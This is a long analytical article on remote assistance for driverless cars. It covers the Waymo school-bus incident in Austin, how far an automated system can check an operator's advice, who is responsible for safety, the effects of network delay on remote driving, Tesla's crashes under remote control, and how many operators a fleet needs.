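The empty Waymo car was approaching the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. After the Waymo car sent the remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", another car went by in the lane to its right. The operator then answered, and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

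The Waymo car was complying with Texas law before it received the answer, and it would have continued to comply if nobody had replied until the bus had finished loading.

The NTSB has not explained the operator's mistake, but one possible cause is the question itself, which asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus whose signals were off. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that developers must formalise remote guidance so that a car can interpret it safely and unambiguously. In Austin, the software may have interpreted "No" without difficulty, but the answer would not have shown which part of the question the operator had got wrong.

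The operator could also have joined as other cars drove by and taken this as a sign that there was no need to stop. Or the images that reached Michigan may have been poor, despite good visibility on the street. The NTSB has not published what the operator saw.

The NTSB also does not give the operator's response time, and it has not found that delay was a cause. Its account was still preliminary in September 2026. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put final findings in early 2027. *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (Talk 1370) reports that the NTSB has since added a similar incident in Austin on 25 March.

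Remote advice does not explain all of Waymo's problems with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo blamed earlier incidents on its own software. The automated driving system (ADS) had a feature to prevent cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. After an update that reached most of the fleet in September 2025, the ADS sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. By 17 November it had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles that prioritised staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out.

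The January incident happened after that fix. Even if the fix worked as Waymo described, it would have depended on the ADS treating the bus's signals as active, and the operator had just told the ADS that they weren't.

NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. It said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. The public record does not show how many of the later incidents involved a remote operator.

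### Can the car reject bad advice?

All the companies that rely on remote advice give similar assurances that the ADS stays in charge and will not carry out an unsafe suggestion. Motional writes that its ADS will not proceed if it detects a risk, "such as an object in the planned path". Nuro designed its ADS to override inputs that could create a risk. Waymo says its ADS can reject any guidance it judges unsafe, and elsewhere in the same letter refers more specifically to unsafe "path suggestions". Waymo tests this in every software release.

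The assurance is most convincing for advice about where to drive, as when Waymo's ADS held back from a suggested path because of a cyclist. In such cases, the operator's advice and the sensor data are largely independent, so a mistake in one need not affect the other.

In Austin, the operator supplied the fact that the software was unsure of. The ADS could still check for children, cars and other obstacles in its way. But a clear lane does not make it legal or safe to pass a loading school bus, because the stop arms protect children who may be about to step out.

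| Advice | What the ADS can check | What it may have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Follow this path around an obstacle | Whether anything is in the path or about to enter it | Whether the path breaks a temporary rule |
| The bus's signals are off | Whether anyone is in the road | Whether traffic must stay stopped |
| The traffic light is green | Whether another vehicle is approaching, if the sensors can see it | Who has the right of way |
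| It is safe to move after a crash | Whether the lane ahead is clear | Whether someone is trapped, if the sensors cannot see them |

The problem can be put in terms of probability. Suppose an ADS estimates a 60% chance that a bus's signals are active, and operators answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the operator says "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to about 3%:

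(0.60 × 0.02) ÷ (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03

The numbers are invented, and the companies have not said whether their software combines evidence this way, but the example shows why an ADS might sensibly accept an answer that turns out to be wrong. The more reliable operators are, the more weight the ADS should give their answers, including the occasional wrong one. The ADS would have had to start out 98% sure that the signals were active to still be 50% sure after a "No". A car that sure would have less reason to ask, although Waymo's cars do sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed.

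Checking can still be useful. A company could require stronger evidence for an answer that releases a car from a cautious stop than for one that keeps it there. It could also ask a second operator when the first contradicts the sensors, though this would lengthen the wait. It is unclear from the Austin account whether Waymo had any such rule.

Koopman comments in his slides on the claim that the computer rejects bad advice: "Apparently not for school buses". Strictly speaking, the Austin incident does not disprove Waymo's claim, because an ADS that refuses guidance it classifies as unsafe can still follow unsafe guidance that it classifies as safe. That protection is much weaker than a reader of the letters might assume. A single incident also cannot show how often the check works, and the companies do not publish how many suggestions their cars reject or how many of the rejected ones were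 wrong.

The share of advice that sensors can check may be falling. Motional says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car get past an unusual stationary obstacle. The figure is now about 6%, which the company attributes to software that is better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional does not break down the other 94%. If many of those interactions are questions about what something means or whether a rule applies, further improvements in the software will leave a larger share of requests where the operator's judgement is hardest to check.

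### Moving after a collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi began to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, without waiting for an operator's answer. Koopman points out that the manoeuvre was supposed to make the scene safer but caused serious further injury. Moving out of a traffic lane after a crash is often sensible, since another vehicle could hit a stationary car. Here it was dangerous because the pedestrian was under the car, which the automated driving system had not taken into account.

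The order of events was different when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was unoccupied and travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately.

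An operator in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb further along the street, where it stayed until the police arrived. These findings are preliminary.

The operator had no part in the braking, and Waymo says its requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and its own model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA is investigating how the car should behave near schools and what it did after the impact.

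This does not show that Waymo has solved the problem Cruise had, because the girl in Santa Monica walked away from the car, while the woman in San Francisco was underneath it. The NTSB does not say how long the Waymo car stood in the lane or what the operator checked before directing it to the kerb. Waymo also says in its letter that when the ADS detects a collision, it is designed to pull over whether or not an operator confirms the collision. If someone were trapped, their safety could depend on the ADS recognising this before it moved the car.

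Making every car wait for a remote operator after a collision would be safer only if the operator could find out where everyone involved had gone, whether anyone was under the car or touching it, and whether emergency crews wanted it left alone. Exterior cameras may not show the ground beneath the car. Calling a passenger or bystander might help, but the car in Santa Monica had no passenger.

### Does an adviser share responsibility for safety?

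Companies that use remote advice say the ADS is responsible for driving. Nuro calls its ADS the only driver and operator when a car is in driverless mode. Interiano likens Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who give information to human truck drivers. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit covered whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving.

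This position has a reasonable safety argument behind it. An operator who only gives advice cannot cause a crash by steering badly, and the car can keep driving itself if the connection drops briefly. Mutzenich and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving a car instructions, such as to move out of a line of traffic, carries less risk of human error than taking direct control.

A car that is safe when nobody answers may still be made unsafe by a wrong answer. The Waymo car in Austin could have waited for the bus to leave, but the reply it received caused the violation.

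Koopman argues from cases like this that advisers share responsibility for safety. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* he returns to the Waymo car that an operator sent through a red light. Whoever decides to enter a junction on red would normally be considered the driver and blamed for a resulting crash, so he asks what the operator was doing if not driving. In his slides he compares the operator to a surgeon who gives a dangerous instruction to a partly automated robot. Few people would blame only the robot's software in that case. He also rejects comparing an operator to a friend whom someone phones for advice, because the person who phones remains accountable for what they do next, but a machine cannot be held accountable.

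In the essay, Koopman says that all current remote assistance involving vehicle motion "probably should be called 'driving'". This seems too broad, because the operator in Austin could answer a question but could not brake when the answer proved wrong. Using the same term for answering questions and braking hides a difference that matters for safety.

Koopman's more recent *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* makes finer distinctions, listing six roles that each have their own part in safety. The duties in the table come from his slides, and the examples show how the roles might apply in practice.

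| Role | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Drive safely | A Tesla employee driving a stranded car at low speed |
| Supervisor | Intervene to keep the car safe | Someone watching a car with the power to stop it |
| Decider | Contribute to a decision about the car's behaviour | The person who answered "No" in Austin |
| Responder | Judge whether the car may move after a collision | The person who directed the car to the kerb in Santa Monica |
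| Standby | Be available and unimpaired | Someone waiting for the next request |
| Maintainer | Correct faults and certify the car as safe to operate | A technician checking a damaged sensor |

The taxonomy lets us say that the operator in Austin had a safety duty without saying that the operator was driving. The companies' practices fit this view better than some of their language does. Waymo withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, and it randomly tests 45% of its operators for drugs and alcohol every three months. Aurora conducts a safety analysis after a crash during a remote session. These precautions would make little sense if operators' mistakes could never affect safety, though a company might take them simply to provide a reliable service.

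There is little public evidence about those mistakes. Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there had been none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, withheld its answer as confidential, as did May Mobility. Aurora replied that its specialists do not operate the trucks. That does not answer the question, because Markey had asked about advice as well as control.

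Koopman thinks an operator and their employer should be accountable where a human driver would be, but only to the extent that they could have avoided contributing to the harm. In Austin, the operator's responsibility would depend on what their screen showed. If the stop arms were clearly visible and there was time to look, the operator made an avoidable mistake. If the picture was poor, or the system encouraged a hasty answer to a confusing question, more of the responsibility would lie with Waymo.

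## How does transmission delay affect remote driving and remote advice?

A remote operator always sees the road slightly late, and the car receives the operator's input later still. How much this matters depends mainly on the operator's task. Steering a car remotely requires fresh pictures several times a second, but answering a question may take the operator several seconds, so a fraction of a second in transmission adds little to the wait.

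### How delay disturbs steering

Suppose a remotely driven car drifts left in its lane. The operator sees this and steers right. The car starts to move back, but the screen still shows it on the left, so the operator keeps steering right. By the time the screen shows the car in the middle of the lane, the car has crossed the middle and is heading for the right-hand edge. The operator then steers left, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

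A simple equation shows when this becomes a problem. Let e be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, v its speed and τ the round-trip delay. The operator points the car back towards the middle at an angle proportional to the error on the screen, and g is how sharply he or she corrects:

Rate of change of e at time t = −v × g × e(t − τ)

How steadily the car returns to the middle depends on v × g × τ, where v is its speed in metres per second, g is the angle in radians that the operator turns it for each metre off course, and τ is the delay in seconds. If the product is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots and swings, but the swings die away. Above 1.57, they grow. With a delay of 300 milliseconds (ms), an operator who turns the car by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for every metre off course would start to overshoot slightly at 30 mph, where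 the product is 0.40. At 10 mph, the product is 0.13, so the car would return smoothly.

The quantity v × τ is the distance the car travels during the delay. An operator can therefore make up for a longer delay by driving more slowly or by correcting more gently, although gentle corrections leave the car off course for longer. The equation leaves out the operator's reaction time and the time the car takes to turn, which both make overshooting more likely, as well as the operator's ability to anticipate, which makes it less likely.

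In an experiment in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot at six levels of delay. They drove more slowly as the delay grew, but their accuracy still fell, and beyond a certain delay they compensated much less well.

In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell described a more extreme response among people operating a remote mechanical hand. Operators tended to "move and wait", making a small movement and stopping until they could see the result before making the next one. This works because the picture catches up while nothing is moving. A remote driver could do the same with a stranded car in an empty car park, but not in moving traffic.

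Poor steering under delay has causes besides human habits. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested software that keeps a vehicle in its lane using camera images. The software's performance also worsened nonlinearly as the network delay grew.

Delay also increases the distance a car travels before it reacts to a hazard. The table gives this extra distance, which excludes the distance travelled while the operator reacts and the car brakes.

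| Round-trip delay | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.13 m | 0.67 m | 2.0 m |
| 300 ms | 0.27 m | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| 500 ms | 0.45 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 700 ms | 0.63 m | 3.1 m | 9.4 m |

During a 300 ms delay, a car travels about 13 feet at 30 mph and about 11 inches at 2 mph.

### Constant delay, varying delay and lost data

A constant delay is easier to get used to than a varying one. If the round trip always takes 300 ms, an operator driving at 30 mph can learn to steer about four metres early. If it varies between 200 and 400 ms, the right distance varies between 2.7 and 5.4 metres, and the operator cannot tell from the picture how early to steer. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which people coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones.

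Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding back every video frame until the slower ones have had time to arrive, but this makes every frame late.

Networks carry video and commands in small packets, some of which never arrive. Resending lost packets adds delay, but if the system does not resend them, the picture may break up or freeze. A frozen picture is particularly misleading because a pedestrian walking into the road appears to be standing still.

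A weak mobile signal can increase the delay, make it less regular and leave less capacity for video, so the system has to compress the pictures more heavily. Because these problems often occur together, it is hard to tell which one an operator is struggling with on a real road, and in some experiments.

### The ETRI experiment

*Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to examine the operator and the passenger at the same time. The researchers work at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) in South Korea.

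They recruited 51 people, with an average age of about 42, to ride as passengers in a simulated car. Six trained staff members took turns driving it remotely. Each passenger rode once with a good connection and once with a degraded one, which gave 102 trials. The good connection had a round-trip delay of less than 50 ms, while the degraded one averaged 300 ms, varied by 100 ms either way, and lost 2% of packets. In each trial, another vehicle cut into the car's lane and the operator had to react.

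The researchers compared the minute before the cut-in, the 8 to 10 seconds of the event and the 30 seconds afterwards. They recorded the car's movements, tracked where the operator and passenger were looking, and measured the passenger's heartbeat.

| Measure | Good connection | Degraded connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | | |
| Large steering inputs | 55.2% | 75.8% |
| Lane invasions in the minute before the cut-in | 14.70 | 23.78 |
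| Change in spread of gaze, from before to during | −3.36 | +21.44 |
| Change in spread of gaze, from before to after | +11.70 | −21.64 |
| Change in scanning speed, from before to after | +4.88% | −6.99% |
| **Passenger** | | |
| Change in heart-rate variability, from before to during | +7.18 | −1.21 |
| Spread of side-to-side gaze during the event | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Change in that spread, from during to after | +41.62% | −6.52% |
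| Change in range of head movement, from during to after | +2.44 | +0.90 |
| Change in blink rate, from during to after | −0.12 | +0.37 |

The steering results match the overshooting explanation. With delay, operators made more large steering inputs, and the car left its lane more often even before the other vehicle cut in. Delay therefore affected ordinary lane keeping as well as emergency responses.

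With the degraded connection, operators scanned a wider area during the event and a narrower one afterwards. Han and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty followed by a simpler, more rigid way of scanning, which could leave an operator less aware of the next hazard. But an operator might also look straight ahead to straighten the car, so gaze alone does not show what the operator has understood.

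The passengers had no control over the car and presumably noticed the delay only through its movements. Their eyes moved from side to side more during the event, and they did not go back to looking around as freely afterwards. The researchers call the increased eye movement and the change in heartbeat "trust decay", and the lasting reduction in looking around "attentional lock-in".

The evidence about trust is the weakest part of the study. Han and colleagues inferred trust from gaze and heartbeat, but a passenger in a swerving car has good reason to be tense and watch the road whether or not they trust the service. The heartbeat measure is the share of gaps between beats that differ from the previous gap by more than 50 ms, and it tends to fall under stress. At 70 beats a minute, a heart beats only 9 to 12 times during the event, so a single gap can change one passenger's score by about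 ten percentage points, more than the average difference between the two conditions. Averaging across 51 people reduces this noise but does not remove it.

The researchers calculated 1,422 features for each trial and kept the 81 that best distinguished the two connections. Even if the connection had made no difference, about 70 of the 1,422 features would be expected to differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The differences in steering, lane keeping and passengers' side-to-side gaze are so clear that chance is unlikely to explain them. The results for heartbeat, blinking and operators' gaze are less certain. Only about 1% of the 81 features were physiological, which works out to one feature.

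A statistical model trained on these features correctly identified a trial's connection 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested it on passengers who were not in the training data, but the same six operators drove everyone, so its accuracy may partly depend on those operators' habits. Han and colleagues acknowledge that results from six trained staff may not apply to other operators, and they plan to repeat the study with more operators.

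The experiment also changed the delay, its variation and the packet loss together, which is realistic but makes it impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the 300 ms delay. Driving in the simulator seems to have been difficult under any conditions, since the car left its lane about once every four seconds even with a good connection. The direction of the steering results is therefore more informative than their size.

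### When does 300 ms become too much?

In an early and often cited 2019 study, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues asked people to drive remotely with an added delay of 0, 150 or 300 ms. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair driving, but 300 ms clearly did, particularly in complex tasks such as driving around pylons. People often tolerated the 300 ms delay in simpler or slower tasks.

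Trautmannsheimer and colleagues then ran their own experiment at the Technical University of Munich with 25 people, mostly young and male. The participants sat in a stationary simulator with a car seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens, and drove past roadworks, a rolling obstacle, pedestrians getting off a bus, a faulty traffic signal and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and used poor or moderate video, then compared these conditions with a best case of no added delay and good video.

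The effects on driving were small. People changed steering direction more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, which again suggests overcorrection. Their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case even at 300 ms when video quality was moderate, but the researchers could not show this for poor video. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with the longer delay, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 7.55. An experiment of this size can easily miss an increase in crashes that would matter a great deal on real roads.

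Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also report that heart rates rose, which they treat as an early sign of overload. But in their table, the interval between heartbeats also gets longer, which would mean a slower heart rate. It would be unwise to rely on this result until they resolve the contradiction.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that a turn of the steering wheel took 413 ms to show up on the screen before the researchers added any delay. Their "300 ms" condition was therefore about 700 ms in total. The small effects may mean that people cope well with delay, or that even the condition with no added delay was slow enough to affect them. Thresholds are hard to compare when researchers report only the delay they added, and the round trip in the ETRI study covers only the network.

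A real car's machinery adds to the network delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a trial over a 5G mobile network in which the combined delay from the network and the steering system reached 750 ms. The researchers considered the system safe below 20 km/h (about 12 mph), but they based this judgement on about four minutes of driving data, not a safety test. At 20 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 ms, almost the same distance as it travels in 300 ms at 30 mph.

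A delay of 300 ms is too long for some tasks at some speeds, but it does not separate safe from unsafe driving in general. The relevant delay is the total time from the operator's input to its visible effect.

### What delays do companies report?

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case delays, and his staff asked follow-up questions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, gives the companies' answers, some of which go beyond the original letters. The final column below is calculated by assuming that data takes equally long in both directions, except for Motional.

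| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Estimated typical round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None given | None given | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms, direction unclear | 200–280 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | None published | 380 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published | 400 ms |
| Tesla | None given | None given | – |
| Waymo, US operators | 150 ms (median) | None given | 300 ms |
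| Waymo, overseas operators | 250 ms (median) | None given | 500 ms |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms, direction unclear | – |

The companies reported these figures themselves and may not have measured the same thing. Some figures may include time spent compressing and displaying video, while others may cover only the network. Motional's figures probably differ so much between directions because video needs much more capacity than a short reply. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its transmissions take longer, and Waymo does not say how much longer.

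The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the range of delays exposes serious risks, and cites a study by Neumeier and colleagues to say that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. But six of the seven companies say their operators do not drive, and the office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. The most important gap in the table is the missing figure for Tesla, the one company that allows remote driving.

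Markey's office and Waymo also disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo says network routing matters much more than physical distance, and that its US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds higher. Both have a point. Light takes roughly 55 to 60 ms to travel through optical fibre from the Philippines to the western United States. That could account for over half of the 100 ms difference between the overseas and US delays, and no improvement to the network could remove it. This doesn't establish whether an extra 100 ms affects the operators' work.

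### Moving a stranded car

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, operators can try changing the destination, restarting the car's systems or nudging the car a short distance forwards or backwards before they drive it remotely. If none of this works, an operator may ask the ADS for direct control. If the ADS grants the request, it enforces the 10 mph limit. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for emergency services or its own staff to reach it.

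The letter is slightly inconsistent about when an operator can take over. It gives a limit of 2 mph in one place, but elsewhere says that direct control starts only when the car is stationary. The system also limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla does not say how good the connection has to be, or what happens if it deteriorates while the operator is driving.

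These limits address the main danger of delay by reducing the distance the car covers before the operator can react. At 10 mph with a 300 ms delay, the car travels 1.3 metres. This may be fine on an empty street, but a car that needs rescuing often has little room around it, possibly less than 1.3 metres.

Waymo's unused tool for clearing a lane on a fast road limits the operator much more. The steering angles are fixed, so the operator can't make a series of overcorrections. Delay would mainly make the car stop later, by a matter of centimetres at 2 mph. A fast road is more dangerous than a car park, but a car left in the lane is also in danger.

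### Crashes during remote driving

Companies must report crashes involving automated cars to NHTSA. Tesla originally redacted its descriptions of what happened, but in May 2026 it stopped doing so for 17 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. The reports now include five collisions that happened while a remote operator was moving the car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises them, and the last column of the table adds how far each car would have travelled in 300 ms.

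| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Distance in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | – | – |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | 13 cm |

In the July 2025 crash, the car would not move and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. The safety monitor reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the car in the January crash also had a safety monitor on board, but no passengers.

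The Houston car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out. While receiving remote support, it went onto a grassy slope and hit the stump. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that this was the first crash Tesla formally recorded as remote operation. Both August crashes happened in narrow gaps, with no passengers on board, and damaged only property.

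Tesla has not published its delay figures, so nobody outside the company can say what part delay played. Delay seems unlikely to have been the main cause in Dallas, where the car would have moved only about five centimetres in 300 ms, although that distance could matter in a very tight space. The operator may have misjudged the width of the gap from the camera images. Delay is a more plausible contributor at 8 or 9 mph, but a poor view, an unfamiliar scene and misjudgement are also plausible.

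Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, notes that all five remote takeovers in NHTSA's data ended in a collision. However, the data includes only crashes, so a takeover that went well would not appear in it. We cannot calculate how often Tesla's operators crash without knowing how often they drive remotely.

Tesla robotaxi crash reports had reached 43 by late November 2026, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The two early crashes under remote control were therefore fast for this fleet. Both happened before Tesla wrote to Markey in March 2026, but its letter did not answer his question about crashes in which remote help had played a part.

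*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, argues that the five interventions cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation. The interventions don't settle this, because a Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop without human help, but a person can still move it afterwards. The crashes are better evidence about the quality of Tesla's remote driving than about its level of automation.

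### Does delay matter for advice?

Waymo says remote driving is far more sensitive to transmission delay than remote advice is, and arithmetic supports this. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.35 metres in 250 ms, Waymo's median one-way delay from overseas. If the total delay is ten seconds, the pedestrian covers 14 metres, about the width of a four-lane road.

Ten seconds is only an example, since Waymo has not given an exact average. If a request took that long, transmission in both directions would account for about half a second, or 5% of the total. The time between question and answer therefore depends mostly on queueing and on how long the operator takes. Moving the operator from the Philippines to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds, enough time for the pedestrian to walk 28 centimetres. If the operator answered two seconds sooner, the pedestrian would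 walk 2.8 metres less before the answer arrived.

The total delay between a car's request and the operator's answer can differ from the age of the information behind the answer. An operator who watches live video until the moment of answering sees pictures that are a fraction of a second old, however long the request waited in the queue. An operator who decides in the first second and then spends five seconds drawing a path is using older information. An operator also uses older information when approving a plan that the car proposed before its request joined the queue. The companies do not report the age of the information, which would be more informative than either the network delay or the total delay.

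How much the age of the operator's information matters depends on what the operator is asked. A closed lane will probably still be closed in a minute, but a traffic signal may change in a few seconds. A gap in oncoming traffic may last only one or two seconds, so asking a remote operator whether there is a gap would be a poor use of remote advice even with an excellent connection.

A stationary car can wait for remote advice, but Waymo's cars sometimes keep driving after requesting it. At 30 mph a car covers 134 metres in ten seconds, so the advice could arrive after the car has passed the place it concerned. The ADS would then have to detect that the advice no longer applied.

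Markey's office is more worried about delay in advice than these figures seem to justify. It argues that every millisecond can count when a car is suddenly in danger, but Waymo says its requests are not designed for avoiding collisions, and Zoox says its operators do not have to respond in real time. The office also asks whether outdated pictures contributed to the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. This seems unlikely, since the bus had its stop arms out before the question and still had them out after the answer.

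The companies mainly reply that the ADS checks the scene again before it acts, so outdated advice should do no harm. In discussing cybersecurity, May Mobility's letter also says that its system prevents the car from carrying out expired commands. The letter does not say how soon a command expires.

Waymo also requires its operators to escalate the problem if delays become significant, and the ADS should pull over if it cannot keep a stable connection. Markey's office takes such procedures as an admission that the cars depend on timely advice, but it would be more accurate to say that the cars may depend on advice to continue the trip. They also depend on it for safety if they cannot find somewhere safe to stop without it. The office is right that the companies' argument assumes they can.

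Checking the scene again works well when something has moved into the car's path, as in Waymo's example of the cyclist, but less well when the meaning of the scene has changed. Suppose a police officer waves a car through a junction, and the car asks a remote operator to interpret the gesture. The operator replies that the car may go, but by then the officer has raised a hand to stop it. An ADS that needed help with the first gesture may not be able to interpret the second.

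## Why do requests for help wait, and for how long?

On most days, cars probably rarely queue for a remote operator, because they need help at different times and a small team can help them one after another. Queues become common when one event, such as a power cut, gives hundreds of cars the same problem within an hour.

### How 70 operators serve 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is one operator for about 43 cars, although some of the cars were probably parked or charging. So few people could cover the fleet partly because answers took "a matter of seconds" on average and the ADS resolved most requests before an operator did. These figures may already be out of date, because by August Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, up from six, according to The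 Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help, but the staffing figure gives a rough upper limit. Waymo provides 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 40 a minute. If a typical request took an operator 30 seconds, 70 operators working without a pause could answer 140 requests a minute, or about 3.5 per trip. The number of requests that need a human answer could be anywhere below that limit, but it must be lower on average or the queue would keep growing.

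The other companies disclose no more. Aurora says only that the frequency of requests "varies". May Mobility treats its request rate as confidential and argues that figures from different companies would not be comparable. Waymo says the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its ADS performs, which is fair, since a question matters little if the car settles it by itself. But outsiders can't work out how close a company's operators are to being overloaded without knowing how many requests reach them and how long each one takes.

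A shared pool of operators works well because requests from different cars are mostly unrelated. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which drives for an average of 20 minutes between requests, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About 24 operators would be busy at a typical moment, and that number would usually vary by about five in either direction. A pool of 70 would practically never run out. If the company instead split the fleet into ten groups of 100 cars, each with its own seven operators, roughly one request in a hundred would find all seven busy, even though operators in other groups were free.

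Waymo's operators need certification for each type of request, so the pool is not completely shared. A specialist team based in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. A car that needs this team could wait while other operators are idle. Waymo does not say how many of the 70 operators are on this team.

### How many cars can one person serve?

The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can control at once. A common version of the calculation uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it when it needs attention:

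Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The added 1 is the vehicle the person is currently helping. If each vehicle drives for 20 minutes between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 41.

Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising several uncrewed aircraft, pointed out that this calculation leaves out the time a vehicle may spend waiting because the person is busy with another one, or has lost track of its situation and needs time to understand it again. They added this waiting time to the interaction time, which lowers the fan-out. If each request in the example also involved 30 seconds of waiting, the fan-out would fall from 41 to 21.

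In a pool like Waymo's, no operator has a fixed set of cars, so it matters why a car is waiting. An operator who is working out what is happening on an unfamiliar street cannot help another car. Time in the queue delays the car but doesn't occupy an operator. In either case, fan-out is better read as an upper limit on cars per operator than as a staffing target. An operator responsible for 41 cars in the example would never have a free moment, and whenever two cars needed help at once, one would have to wait.

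Remote driving needs far more people than remote advice, because the operator is occupied the whole time the vehicle is moving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven lorries in the Dutch province of South Holland. With one operator for every two vehicles, the lorries completed over 95% of their planned distance and waited less than ten minutes on average for an operator. A wait of that length may be acceptable for a lorry in a depot, but not for a taxi stopped in a junction.

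Estimates for driverless fleets are much more optimistic. In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) proposed a national system modelled on air traffic control and calculated that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers if 10% of vehicles were driverless. This figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's 43 cars per operator, partly because most of those human drivers would not be on the road at any given moment.

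*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate of how many remote operators driverless cars would need. Goodall assumed that a car would need help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case would take five minutes. On those assumptions, one operator who was always busy could support 4,764 moving cars, and 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States.

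Goodall's assumption about how often cars need help looks much too low for today's services. Disengagements count only the times a test car left automated mode, not the precautionary and routine requests that Waymo's cars also send. Waymo may also keep many operators in reserve. Either could explain why it has about a hundred times as many operators per car as Goodall's figures imply. Without the request rate, it is impossible to tell how much each contributes.

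### Requests that arrive together

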